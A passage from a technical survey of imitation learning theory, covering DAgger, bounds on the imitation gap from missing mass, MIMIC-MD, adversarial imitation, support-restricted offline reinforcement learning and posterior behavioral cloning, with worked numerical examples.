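About $\mu H$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, make $\mu H\gamma_N$ a constant, and the bound becomes $\mu H\varepsilon_N$ plus that constant.

The term $\varepsilon_N$ also has to be small, so the policy class must contain one policy that predicts the demonstrator well over all the states visited, including the unusual ones that early policies reached by mistake. As Bagnell states the guarantee, either the prediction problem becomes too hard for the learner or some policy along the way imitates well. The theory requires unlimited data in each round or, with a fixed number of runs per round, a number of rounds that grows with $\mu^2H^2$. It does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex, although Bagnell reports that the method often works in such cases.

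In practice far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A person demonstrated the steering, and the learner fitted a linear function from a shrunken image of the screen to a steering angle. Each of 20 rounds added one lap, about 1,000 examples. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the demonstrator's laps were so alike that the extra ones added no information about how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15.

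Bagnell puts the clone's failures at three to four per lap and rules out two explanations, overfitting and the limits of a linear function. The clone predicted new recordings from the demonstrator almost as well as the ones it had trained on, and DAgger succeeded with a linear function. The remaining explanation is that the clone encountered different states from the demonstrator, the problem Pomerleau had foreseen.

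In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the state of the game. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the recordings never showed what to do when right up against one, and the clone often got stuck there. DAgger learned to get free and covered about 3,000 units of stages that averaged a little over 4,200. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on reading handwritten words of about eight letters, one letter at a time. Errors have much less room to build up in this task, where only one input, the previous letter, depends on the learner's earlier guesses. A classifier that ignored neighbouring letters got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter as an extra input raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%.

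DAgger requires much more of the demonstrator than behaviour cloning does, because the demonstrator has to stay available throughout training and choose actions for states it would never have got into. A human driver has to name the right steering angle while the car does something else, without feeling the effect of their own corrections. Someone also has to let the early policies run, which is harmless in a video game but may not be on a public road. Pomerleau's shifted images were an easy substitute for the demonstrator's answers, because simple geometry gives the right steering for a van that is a metre off centre.

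Even unlimited access to the demonstrator does not help if mistakes are irreversible. If the road runs along a cliff, the first wrong turn loses all the reward still to come, so $\mu$ is as large as $H$ and $\mu H\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ is again quadratic in $H$. No action at the bottom of the cliff earns any reward, so the demonstrator's answers are useful only on the road, which the original recordings already cover. On the hundred-step road, a learner trained with DAgger that errs once in a thousand steps loses the same 4.9 points as a clone with that error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case over tasks, no method that questions the demonstrator during training, including DAgger, can improve on behaviour cloning.

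## How many demonstrations are needed when states can be listed, 2019 to 2021

The bound $H^2\varepsilon$ takes the clone's error rate as given. It does not show how many demonstrations a learner needs to reach that rate, or whether another method could lose less with the same demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues noted in 2020 that Ross and Bagnell's three-state example does not settle the second question. The example assumes that the clone takes the wrong first action with probability $\varepsilon H$, but a single recorded run shows the right action in both states the demonstrator visits, so a learner that copied the recording would lose nothing.

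Rajaraman and colleagues asked instead how large the gap must be after $n$ recorded runs. They studied tasks with a finite number $|S|$ of states and rewards between 0 and 1 per step. The learner may use any policy, including one that acts differently in the same state at different steps, so realizability holds automatically. In effect, the learner fills in a table with $|S|$ entries for each of the $H$ steps. Unless stated otherwise, the bounds below are on the imitation gap averaged over draws of the demonstrations, $J(\pi_E)-\mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)]$.

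### The chance of meeting an unseen state

When the demonstrator is deterministic, the clone copies the recorded action wherever it has one and takes an arbitrary action elsewhere. On the demonstrator's own runs, it can be wrong only in a state that no recorded run visited at that step.

If the demonstrator is in a certain state at step $h$ with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs all miss that state with probability $(1-p)^n$. The state therefore adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected probability of being somewhere unseen. This is small for common states, because the recordings almost certainly include them, and also for extremely rare ones, because the clone hardly ever meets them. The worst value is $p=1/(n+1)$, which contributes less than $4/(9n)$. Adding up over all states gives

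$$\sum_{s}d_h^{\pi_E}(s)\big(1-d_h^{\pi_E}(s)\big)^n\le\frac{4|S|}{9n}.$$

Statisticians call the probability of the unseen states the missing mass. Here it limits the clone's error rate at every step, so the quadratic bound becomes

$$J(\pi_E)-\mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)]\le\min\Big\{H,\ \frac{4|S|H^2}{9n}\Big\}.$$

An example is a road of 100 steps that is in one of 21 states at each step. It is ordinary with probability 0.8, and each of 20 unusual situations, such as a fallen branch or a closed lane, has probability 0.01. The table compares the bound for this road with the general bound, which uses only the number of states. A bound above 100 guarantees nothing, since a run cannot lose more than 100 points.

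| Recorded runs | Unseen probability per step | Bound on the gap for this road | General bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.073 | 732 | 933 |
| 500 | 0.0013 | 13 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000086 | 0.09 | 93 |

On this road the unseen probability falls exponentially once $n$ is well above 100, because each situation comes up about once in a hundred runs at any given step. The general bound falls only as $1/n$, because for every $n$ it has to cover tasks whose rare situations have a probability near $1/n$. It guarantees a gap of at most one point only after about 93,000 runs, or four times as many if the road is twice as long.

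Rajaraman and colleagues showed that when the demonstrator acts at random, the average gap can be bounded independently of the number of actions. Applying the quadratic bound directly would give a slower rate, because with $|A|$ actions to choose from, the recorded action frequencies approach the true ones only in proportion to $\sqrt{|A|/n}$ in total variation. Their proof instead treats the demonstrator as if it made its random choices in advance, writing an endless list of actions for each state and step and using the next entry at each visit. A clone that reproduces the recorded frequencies has the same average value as a second clone that always plays the first entry wherever the recordings reveal it. Averaged over the lists, a policy that plays the first entry everywhere, even in unseen states, earns exactly as much as the demonstrator. This policy differs from the second clone only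 on runs that reach an unseen state, which have probability at most $|S|H\ln n/n$. The average gap is therefore at most $|S|H^2\ln n/n$.

This result depends on averaging over the data. As with the ten junctions, a single clone may do better or worse than the demonstrator, and the difference can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt n$.

### A task on which no learner does better

To show that the $H^2$ factor is unavoidable, Rajaraman and colleagues built a task around the worst case of the missing-mass argument. It has one common state, $|S|-2$ rare states that each come up with probability $1/(n+1)$, and a bad state. For each state and step, an independent random draw fixes which action the demonstrator takes. Taking that action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a fresh draw from the common and rare states. Any other action sends the learner to the bad state, where it earns nothing for the rest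 of the run.

Because the draws are independent, the recordings contain no information about the right action in an unseen state, so a learner can only guess there. It meets an unseen state in the first half of the run with probability of order $\min\{1,|S|H/n\}$, and a wrong guess loses at least the $H/2$ points of the second half. So every method has an average gap of at least order $\min\{H,|S|H^2/n\}$ on some task of this kind, which matches cloning's upper bound up to a constant.

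With 20 rare states, two actions, 100 steps per run and 1,000 recorded runs, the policy has a 0.0074 probability at each step of reaching a state that doesn't appear in the recordings. It has to guess there, and half its guesses are wrong. The average gap is then 16.5 points, and doubling the length of the run raises it to 59. With 100 steps but 10,000 recorded runs, and each rare state ten times rarer, the gap falls to 1.8.

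The demonstrator in this task always earns the maximum reward, so the result also applies to the optimality gap. Knowing that the demonstrator is optimal therefore does not help the learner.

The learner also gains nothing by asking the demonstrator questions. Suppose it has no recordings but can carry out $n$ runs itself, and the demonstrator names the right action in every state it reaches, as in DAgger. If the learner ever ignores the answer, it drops into the bad state and learns nothing more about the other states on that run. It therefore learns most by following the answer every time, which gives it the same data as $n$ ordinary demonstrations.

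### When the demonstrator can get back

The bad state is an extreme case because no policy can leave it, so a single mistake may ruin the whole run. In practice, methods that query the demonstrator often beat cloning. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues explained the difference in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (2021) using the recoverability $\mu$, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the demonstrator then takes over.

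Their interactive learner carries out one run per round, gets the demonstrator's action for every state on it, and updates its policy. The final policy picks one of the $n$ rounds at random and uses that round's policy for the whole run. In a table of states, some policy agrees with the demonstrator everywhere, so the best error rate in hindsight, which was an unknown in DAgger's guarantee, is zero. What remains is an average error rate of order $|S|/n$ on the learner's own states. Multiplying by $\mu H$ gives an imitation gap of order

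$$\frac{\mu|S|H}{n}.$$

No interactive method can improve on this order in the worst case once $n$ is at least $|S|H$. The proof reuses the task with the bad state but multiplies every reward by $\mu/H$, so that the worst mistake lowers the total reward by $\mu$.

Without interaction, the gap can be of order $|S|H^2/n$ even when $\mu$ is 1. To prove this, Rajaraman and colleagues gave the bad state one action that leads straight out of it. The demonstrator would take this action at once, so it would lose almost no reward after a mistake. But the demonstrator never visits the bad state, so the recordings don't show which action leads out. If there are at least $H$ actions, a learner that tries them blindly has a good chance of not finding the right one before the run ends. An interactive learner that falls into the bad state can ask the demonstrator which action to take.

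The 2020 and 2021 results do not conflict, because the 2020 result depends on a task in which the learner cannot recover from a mistake, whereas the 2021 result assumes that it can. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) makes the same distinction for a learner with a fixed error rate.

### Knowing the dynamics

A learner can also find its own way back if it knows where each action leads. In the "known-transition" setting of Rajaraman and colleagues, the learner has $n$ demonstrations and the exact transition probabilities, perhaps from a simulator, but still no rewards. Their method, MIMIC-MD, works as follows:

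1. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and copies the demonstrator in every state that appears in the first half.
2. From the second half, it estimates how often the demonstrator is in each state, taking each action, after having passed through a state missing from the first half.
3. It then chooses actions for the missing states so that the clone's own frequencies, which it can calculate from the transition probabilities, match these estimates as closely as possible.

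Estimation is only necessary for runs that leave the copied states. The probability of having left them by step $h$ is at most of order $|S|h/n$. When a set of $|S|$ outcomes has total probability $m$, the error in estimating their frequencies from $n$ runs is of order $\sqrt{|S|m/n}$. With $m=|S|h/n$ this comes to $|S|\sqrt h/n$, and adding up over the steps gives $|S|H^{3/2}/n$. Plain cloning can lose $|S|h/n$ at step $h$, which adds up to $|S|H^2/n$. The full guarantee for a deterministic demonstrator is an imitation gap of order

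$$\min\Big\{H\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{n}},\ \frac{|S|H^{3/2}}{n}\Big\}.$$

In 2020 the best lower bound for this setting was $|S|H/n$. It came from a task in which the learner stays in its starting state for the whole run, so knowing the dynamics does not help if no demonstration starts in that state.

That left a factor of $\sqrt H$ unexplained. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that this factor is unavoidable. In their example, the learner waits in one state and moves to a junction with probability about $1/n$ at each step. One exit earns 1 per step from then on and the other earns nothing. A coin toss for each step fixed which exit the demonstrator takes at that step. For a constant fraction of the steps, none of the $n$ recordings shows the demonstrator at the junction. The number of good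 choices among the first $h$ steps is then uncertain by about $\sqrt h$, so the demonstrator's expected reward at step $h$ is uncertain by about $\sqrt h/n$, which adds up to $H^{3/2}/n$ over the run. Because the learner doesn't know which exit earns the reward, it has to match the demonstrator's value under every possible reward, and a policy that did so would reveal that value more precisely than the data allow.

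So with three or more states, $H^{3/2}$ is the right power of $H$, while with two states the gap is nearly linear in $H$. The same paper shows that MIMIC-MD's matching problem is solvable in polynomial time, a question the 2020 paper left open.

The coin tosses make the demonstrator suboptimal. An optimal one would take the good exit every time, so a single visit to the junction would reveal which exit is good. Rajaraman and colleagues reduce the gap in this example to order $H/n$, up to logarithms, when the learner knows the dynamics and knows that the demonstrator is optimal. For any three-state task that gives a reward only at the last step, they reach $1/n$ with no dependence on $H$. Their method can match the demonstrator's probability of reaching any one chosen state with an average error of order $1/n$. They left open whether a single policy can do this for all states at once, which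 would reduce the general gap to $|S|H/n$.

The table sets all the constants to 1 and takes 22 states, 100 steps and 10,000 runs.

| What the learner has | Order of the imitation gap | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations only, whatever $\mu$ is | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/n$ | 22 |
| Demonstrations and exact dynamics | $\lvert S\rvert H^{3/2}/n$ | 2.2 |
| The demonstrator's answers on the learner's own runs, $\mu=1$ | $\mu\lvert S\rvert H/n$ | 0.22 |

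A learner that sees rewards but has no demonstrator needs far more data. For reinforcement learning, Rajaraman and colleagues cite a rate of $\sqrt{H^3|S||A|/n}$ for the gap to the optimal policy. With two actions, getting within one point of the optimum takes on the order of 44 million runs, compared with 220,000 demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator.

### Discounted tasks and adversarial imitation

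*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, by Xu, Li and Yu, carries the analysis over to tasks with no fixed end, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the horizon. Let rewards lie between $-1$ and 1. Write $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ for the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted. The imitation gap is bounded in two stages:

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(\rho_{\pi_E},\rho_{\hat\pi})\le\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s),\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

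The first inequality converts a difference in behaviour into a difference in reward. The second accounts for distribution shift, since a small difference in actions can grow by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ as it moves the clone into other states. Behaviour cloning controls only the last expression, so its bound includes both factors. If the average KL divergence from demonstrator to clone is $\varepsilon$, the bound is $2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$. For a deterministic demonstrator, a realizable, finite policy class $\Pi$ and $m$ independent state-action examples, the gap is at most $2(\log|\Pi|+\log(1/\delta))/((1-\gamma)^2m)$ with probability $1-\delta$.

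Adversarial imitation works on the middle expression directly. Its best-known form is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. One network learns to classify state-action pairs as coming from the demonstrator or the learner. The policy then trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises as the network rates its pairs more likely to be the demonstrator's. This requires running the policy, in the real environment or a simulator, but no real rewards and no further answers from the demonstrator. Matching $\rho_{\hat\pi}$ to $\rho_{\pi_E}$ gives a bound on the gap with only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a total variation of 0.01 between the two $\rho$ distributions limits the gap to 2 points out of a possible 200. A total variation of 0.01 between the policies' actions on the demonstrator's states allows a gap of up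 to the full 200.

But an error of 0.01 is much harder to reach by matching recorded frequencies than by cloning. In a table of states, matching has an error of order $\sqrt{|S|/n}$ at each step, which gives a total gap of order $H\sqrt{|S|/n}$. Cloning's bound of $|S|H^2/n$ grows faster with $H$ but also shrinks faster with $n$. The two bounds are equal at $n=|S|H^2$, which is 220,000 runs for 22 states and 100 steps. Below that number, matching has the smaller bound, which becomes informative after a few dozen runs, while cloning's takes a few thousand. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that Xu, Li and Yu's analysis of GAIL implicitly assumes known dynamics, so part of matching's advantage comes from extra information.

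Xu, Li and Yu compared imitation methods on three simulated walking and running tasks, giving each method three demonstrations from a trained policy. DAgger could also keep requesting more. Cloning fell behind GAIL as the effective horizon grew. With plenty of demonstrations, cloning was competitive again, which is consistent with the bounds.

Even a gap linear in $H$ is a pessimistic prediction for such tasks, since adversarial methods have come close to the demonstrator's performance on thousand-step runs after a single demonstration. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, attribute this to the structure of the tasks. A walking robot that falls over earns no further reward. Suppose the recordings lack some posture at step 10 but show the demonstrator upright at every later step. The learner can match those later steps only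 by choosing an action at step 10 that keeps it upright, so the later data make up for the missing posture. For a class of finite tasks with this feature, they prove a gap of order $\min\{1,\sqrt{|S|/n}\}$, with no dependence on $H$. The bad state that harms behaviour cloning therefore helps the adversarial learner. If every state instead leads only to itself, later steps don't help the learner choose earlier actions, and $H\sqrt{|S|/n}$ is the best possible guarantee for the method they study.

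### From tables of states to neural networks

A camera image of 30 by 32 black or white pixels has $2^{960}$ possible values, about $10^{289}$. With that many states, the bound $|S|H^2/n$ is useless for any feasible $n$. If the inputs are continuous, the demonstrator may never return to exactly the same state, so practically every state is unseen.

Neural networks handle unseen images by applying what they learned from similar ones. The missing-mass argument excludes this by assuming that the clone learns nothing about unseen states, and the lower bound excludes it by making the demonstrator's actions independent across states. Neither result therefore shows that a network needs so many demonstrations. The upper bound also does not guarantee a network's performance, even when there are few states. It assumes that the clone reproduces every recorded action of a deterministic demonstrator,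 but a network may not, because training on one state changes its output in others.

Rajaraman and colleagues moved closer to such learners by studying demonstrators that follow a linear rule, choosing the action with the highest score, where the score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. If the weights may differ at every step, cloning's gap is of order $dH^2/n$, up to logarithms, so the number of features replaces the number of states. If the weights are the same throughout, the gap falls to $dH/n$, because each run gives $H$ examples of one rule instead of one example of each of $H$ rules. Part of the $H^2$ in the table-based bound therefore comes from learning each step separately, which a network that uses the same weights at every step does not do.

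The guarantee for the linear rule applies to a special learning algorithm that compresses the data, not to gradient descent. MIMIC-MD is harder to extend because it requires identifying the states where its copy is certain to be right. In a table, those are the states that appear in the demonstrations. For a linear rule with two actions and evenly spread features, the share of states where the data do not determine the action is of order $d^{3/2}/n$, up to logarithms, rather than the $d/n$ suggested by a table with $d$ entries.

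## What the demonstrations leave out, 2019 to 2026

The bounds for tabular problems compare the clone with the demonstrator, so they shrink as demonstrations accumulate. The clone's gap to the optimal policy does not necessarily shrink, because more recordings of the same demonstrator won't show an action that the demonstrator never takes.

To separate this loss from the others, let $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ be the best supported policy, meaning the best of the policies that use only actions the demonstrator takes with positive probability. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it this way. The optimality gap then has three parts:

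$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{\big[J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi_{\text{sup}})\big]}_{\text{support restriction}}+\underbrace{\big[J(\pi_{\text{sup}})-J(\pi_E)\big]}_{\text{poor choices within the support}}+\underbrace{\big[J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{imitation gap}}.$$

The first two parts are never negative, and they add up to the demonstrator's shortfall. On the road with ten junctions, the demonstrator that gives way 40% of the time falls 6 points short of the optimum. All 6 belong to the second part, because giving way is within the demonstrator's support. The demonstrator gives way at all ten junctions in only about one run in 10,000, but the best policy within that support can do so every time by combining good actions from different runs. A demonstrator that never gives way falls 10 points short, and all 10 belong to the first part.

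### A choice among three actions

Suppose a task has a single decision and three actions, worth 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The demonstrator takes the first action 90% of the time, the second 10% of the time and the third never, so its policy has value $0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.9=0.72$. A log-loss clone copies the observed frequencies, which on average equal the demonstrator's probabilities, so its average value is also 0.72 whatever the number of demonstrations. The best policy within the demonstrator's support always takes the second action and earns 0.9. The value bias of 0.28 is therefore the sum of 0.10 from support restriction and 0.18 from poor choices within the support, with an average imitation gap of zero.

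Clones differ in ways the average doesn't show. With 20 demonstrations, there is a $0.9^{20}\approx12\%$ chance that none includes the second action, in which case the clone gives it probability zero. The last column of the table shows the average reward a learner could get by always taking the best action that appears in its demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Chance that the second action is missing | Clone's average value | Best recorded action, average value |
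| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 0.72 | 0.720 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.72 | 0.782 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.72 | 0.876 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.72 | 0.900 |

More demonstrations can raise the last column to 0.9 but no higher. Using the same recordings more cleverly doesn't remove the gap either. Suppose the third action, which is missing from the recordings, is worth either 1.0 or 0. The recordings have the same distribution in both cases, even if they include the reward for each recorded action. A learner that takes the third action with probability $q$, and otherwise the second, falls short of the optimum by $0.1(1-q)$ if the third action is worth 1.0 and by $0.9q$ if it is worth 0. The larger of these losses is smallest at $q=0.1$, where both equal 0.09, however many demonstrations there are. Guaranteeing a smaller loss requires information from another source, such as a different demonstrator or a trial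 of the third action.

A learner can recover the second part of the gap more easily if it can judge the actions it has seen, for instance from recorded rewards. In *EMaQ*, Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020) studied a policy that draws $N$ actions from the demonstrator's distribution and takes the one with the highest value. They proved that one draw gives the demonstrator's value, that more draws never make the policy worse, and that its value approaches that of the best policy within the demonstrator's support as $N$ grows. In the three-action task, the value with $N$ draws is $0.9-0.2\times0.9^N$.

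In longer tasks the remaining loss adds up over the steps. Let $\Delta(s,N)$ be the average amount by which the best of $N$ draws falls short of the best supported action in state $s$. Ghasemipour and colleagues bound the total loss after the first action by

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max_s\Delta(s,N).$$

If the three-action choice comes up at every step and does not affect later states, then with $\gamma=0.99$, 20 draws give $\Delta=0.024$ and a loss of 2.4. The best supported policy earns 90 points. In experiments on standard simulated control tasks, surprisingly small changes to the data-collecting policy were enough for good performance.

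### The cost of restricting the actions

A bound on the first part comes from work on reinforcement learning with recorded data. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, allow only actions that the demonstrator takes with probability above a threshold $\epsilon$. A threshold of zero gives exactly the demonstrator's support, and a higher one also excludes its rare actions. For any function $Q$ of states and actions, define two operations:

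$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big],\qquad(\mathcal{T}_\epsilon Q)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a':\,\pi_E(a'\mid s')>\epsilon}Q(s',a')\big].$$

Let $Q^\star$ be the value of each action when every later choice is optimal, and $Q^\star_\epsilon$ its value when every later choice is the best allowed one. The constant $\alpha$ is the largest loss from applying the restriction once, at the next step, and choosing freely afterwards:

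$$\alpha(\epsilon)=\max_{s,a}\big|(\mathcal{T}Q^\star)(s,a)-(\mathcal{T}_\epsilon Q^\star)(s,a)\big|.$$

The bound is

$$\max_{s,a}\big|Q^\star(s,a)-Q^\star_\epsilon(s,a)\big|\le\frac{\alpha(\epsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

To prove it, write $D$ for the left-hand side. Since $\mathcal{T}$ leaves $Q^\star$ unchanged and $\mathcal{T}_\epsilon$ leaves $Q^\star_\epsilon$ unchanged,

$$Q^\star-Q^\star_\epsilon=(\mathcal{T}Q^\star-\mathcal{T}_\epsilon Q^\star)+(\mathcal{T}_\epsilon Q^\star-\mathcal{T}_\epsilon Q^\star_\epsilon).$$

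The first bracket is at most $\alpha$. The second is at most $\gamma D$, because the two functions differ by at most $D$ and the operation discounts that difference by one step. So $D\le\alpha+\gamma D$, which rearranges to the bound $D\le\alpha/(1-\gamma)$.

If the three-action choice again recurs at every step with $\gamma=0.99$, a threshold of zero gives $\alpha=0.99\times0.1=0.099$ and a bound of 9.9 points out of a possible 100, which equals the actual loss. A threshold of 0.2 excludes the second action too and raises the loss to 29.7 points. In a real task, nobody can calculate $\alpha$ from the demonstrations, because it depends on the value of actions they don't contain.

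*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method called BEAR, which keeps the learned policy within the data's support. A learner that estimates action values from recordings usually takes a maximum over all actions at the next state. If it overestimates an action missing from the data, nothing in the data corrects the error, and the maximum passes it back to earlier states. For a general set of allowed policies, Kumar and colleagues bound the distance from the optimum by the sum of two terms. The first is $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, where $\alpha$ measures the suboptimality caused by restricting the policies and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The second is the value-estimation error multiplied by a coefficient that grows as the allowed policies move away from the data. Allowing more policies lowers the first term and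 raises the second.

Their restriction limits which actions the policy may take, but not their probabilities. Keeping the probabilities close to the demonstrator's would be safer for the estimates but would leave much of the second part of the gap open. In the three-action task, a policy within a KL divergence of 0.1 of the demonstrator can take the second action at most 26% of the time and earns at most 0.75. Always taking it requires a divergence of 2.3. Mao and colleagues prove more generally that if the divergence is at most $\kappa$ in every state, the improvement over the demonstrator is at most proportional to $\sqrt\kappa$.

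### Actions that the clone drops

Developers often treat cloning as a first stage and then improve the policy by reinforcement learning, which runs it and makes the actions that led to success more likely. If the clone gives an action probability zero, these runs never include it. In the three-action task, the unlucky clone that saw only the first action would earn 0.7 on every trial run, with no sign that anything better exists. (Later training of a small language model that copies a larger one likewise depends on whether the small model ever produces good answers.)

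*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) constructs two tasks with the same demonstrator policy. With fewer than $1/(20\epsilon)$ demonstrations, there is a probability of at least one half that every policy within the clone's support is more than $\epsilon$ worse than the demonstrator. The learner cannot tell from the clone's own runs which of the two tasks it faces, so in at least one of them it stays half a point or more short of the optimum on average, however many trial runs it makes. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that standard cloning has the best possible rate for the average imitation gap, but that average does not measure whether the policy can improve later.

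What later training needs at a minimum, in such cases, is a positive number $c$ such that

$$\hat\pi_h(a\mid s)\ge c\,\pi_{E,h}(a\mid s)\quad\text{for every state, action and step.}$$

Suppose the clone gives each of the demonstrator's actions at least $c$ times the probability that the demonstrator gives it. Finding any one of these actions by sampling from the clone then takes, on average, at most $1/c$ times as many draws as sampling from the demonstrator. If the clone has dropped one of these actions, $c$ is zero and there is no finite bound.

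One remedy is to take a random action with some small probability at every step, but this also disturbs the policy in states where the demonstrations leave no doubt about the right action. With a probability of 0.01 per step, 63% of hundred-step runs contain at least one random action, and on a task with an inescapable bad state, one may be enough to lose the rest of the run. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that a policy can keep cloning's worst-case rate of $|S|H^2\log n/n$ only if its probability of a random action is at most of the order of that rate. The allowed probability therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of demonstrations grows, and so does $c$.

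Their method adds variety only where the demonstrator's behaviour is uncertain. It starts from a uniform prior, under which all possible action probabilities are equally plausible, and averages over the policies that might have produced the recordings. If $n(s)$ recordings pass through state $s$ at a given step and $n(s,a)$ of them take action $a$, this average gives the action a probability of

$$\frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+|A|}.$$

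If 20 demonstrations of the three-action task all show the first action, the average gives the actions probabilities of 21/23, 1/23 and 1/23. The final policy mixes this average with the ordinary clone, giving the average a weight of about $1/\max\{|A|,H,\log(Hn)\}$, which here is one third. The second action then has a probability of 1/69, compared with 1/10 for the demonstrator. The third action has the same probability as the second, because the recordings do not show whether the demonstrator never takes an action or has just not taken it yet. Later trials could therefore discover the optimum here, although the theory gives no guarantee for actions outside the demonstrator's support.

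When the states can be listed in a table, the mixed policy keeps cloning's rate for the average imitation gap. With high probability, it also achieves a $c$ of about $1/(|A|+H)$, up to logarithms, for actions that the demonstrator takes with probability up to about $1/|A|$. For more common actions, the guarantee is weaker by a factor of up to $|A|$. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that no method with cloning's rate can guarantee a $c$ much larger than $1/|A|$, so the mixed policy's guarantee is close to the best possible when $H$ is no larger than $|A|$. The extra variety does little harm because it is added mostly in states with few recordings, where the clone may be wrong anyway.

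A robot arm has continuous actions and rarely sees the same state twice, so counting is impossible. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train an ensemble of predictors, each on a random resample of the demonstrations. Where the predictors disagree, the demonstrations give little information about what the demonstrator would do. The method adds noise to the recorded actions in proportion to this disagreement, then trains a diffusion model (a network that turns random noise into an action in several steps) on the altered recordings.

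The policies were tested in two robot simulators, Robomimic and Libero. Improving a policy involved running it 2,000 times on a task and training a value estimate on the successes and failures. The policy then drew several actions at each step and carried out the one with the highest estimate. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Standard cloning | Equal noise everywhere | Posterior cloning |
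| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 Libero kitchen tasks, before | 22.2 | 20.9 | 23.5 |
| 16 Libero kitchen tasks, after | 36.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Robomimic lifting task, before | 71.0 | 68.0 | 69.7 |
| Robomimic lifting task, after | 68.1 | 76.1 | 81.3 |

One experiment used a real robot arm and ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice runs, the standard clone succeeded in 5 of 20 trials, up from 3, and the posterior clone in 13, up from 7. These figures are rough because each comes from only 20 trials.

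Another test used different policies to collect the practice runs and to supply actions afterwards. On the lifting task, practice runs from the standard clone combined with actions from the posterior clone gave 82.7% success, as good as using the posterior clone for both. The reverse combination gave 29.4%. The gain therefore came from the wider choice of actions at the end, as the best-of-$N$ analysis would suggest, and not from better exploration.

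### Coverage during training

A network approaches the recorded frequencies gradually, and Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) found in *Beyond Validation Loss* that it can lose useful behaviour during training. They tested robot policies at many points, several times from each starting position, and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. This is the ordinary success rate when $k$ is 1, and for large $k$ it shows how many starting positions the policy can succeed from at all.

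The many-attempt score peaked early and then fell while the ordinary success rate was still rising. This can happen if the policy gets better at easy positions and worse at hard ones. Suppose its success rate rises from 50% to 80% at one position and falls from 10% to zero at another. The average success rate rises from 30% to 40%, but the average chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls from 83% to 50%. Sun and colleagues link the change to overfitting because the predictions of two policies trained on separate sets of 200 demonstrations first became more similar and later diverged.

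The lost behaviour affected later training. On a simulated threading task, an earlier version of the policy and the final one had similar ordinary success rates. Retraining on successful runs from the earlier version gave a success rate of 37%, compared with 32% for retraining on those from the final version, even though both versions had made the same number of practice runs. A method proposed in the same paper chooses the version without running the robot. It compares a policy's sampled actions with actions in recordings held back from training, and looks for a balance between the error of its best samples and that of its worst.

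Sun and colleagues also tested posterior cloning. It improved success within ten attempts but lowered single-attempt success on some tasks, a drop Wagenmaker and colleagues had not seen in their experiments. Sun and colleagues suggest this is probably because the method alters the recorded action but not the camera image, so the two may no longer match. Their alternative generates new images and actions together. With it, success over many attempts did not fall late in training, and the single-attempt success rate stayed the same or improved.

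### When the recordings oversample some states

Demonstrations can also include every necessary state and action but in the wrong proportions. A camera may record more often in one room than in another, or a sensor may fail every summer. Each recorded action is still the demonstrator's, but the states no longer come from $d^{\pi_E}$, the distribution the quadratic bound assumes.

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses Ross and Bagnell's three-state example to show that the bound can fail when the recordings underrepresent a state the demonstrator visits. In that example the clone takes the wrong first action with probability $\varepsilon H$ and loses $\varepsilon H^2$ on average. The starting state makes up a share $1/H$ of the demonstrator's run. If it makes up a smaller share $\delta$ of the recordings,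 the clone's measured error rate is $\delta\varepsilon H$. The bound is $H^2$ times that rate, or $\delta\varepsilon H^3$, which is less than the true loss. With $H=100$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\delta=0.001$, the bound is 1 point, but the clone loses 10 on average.

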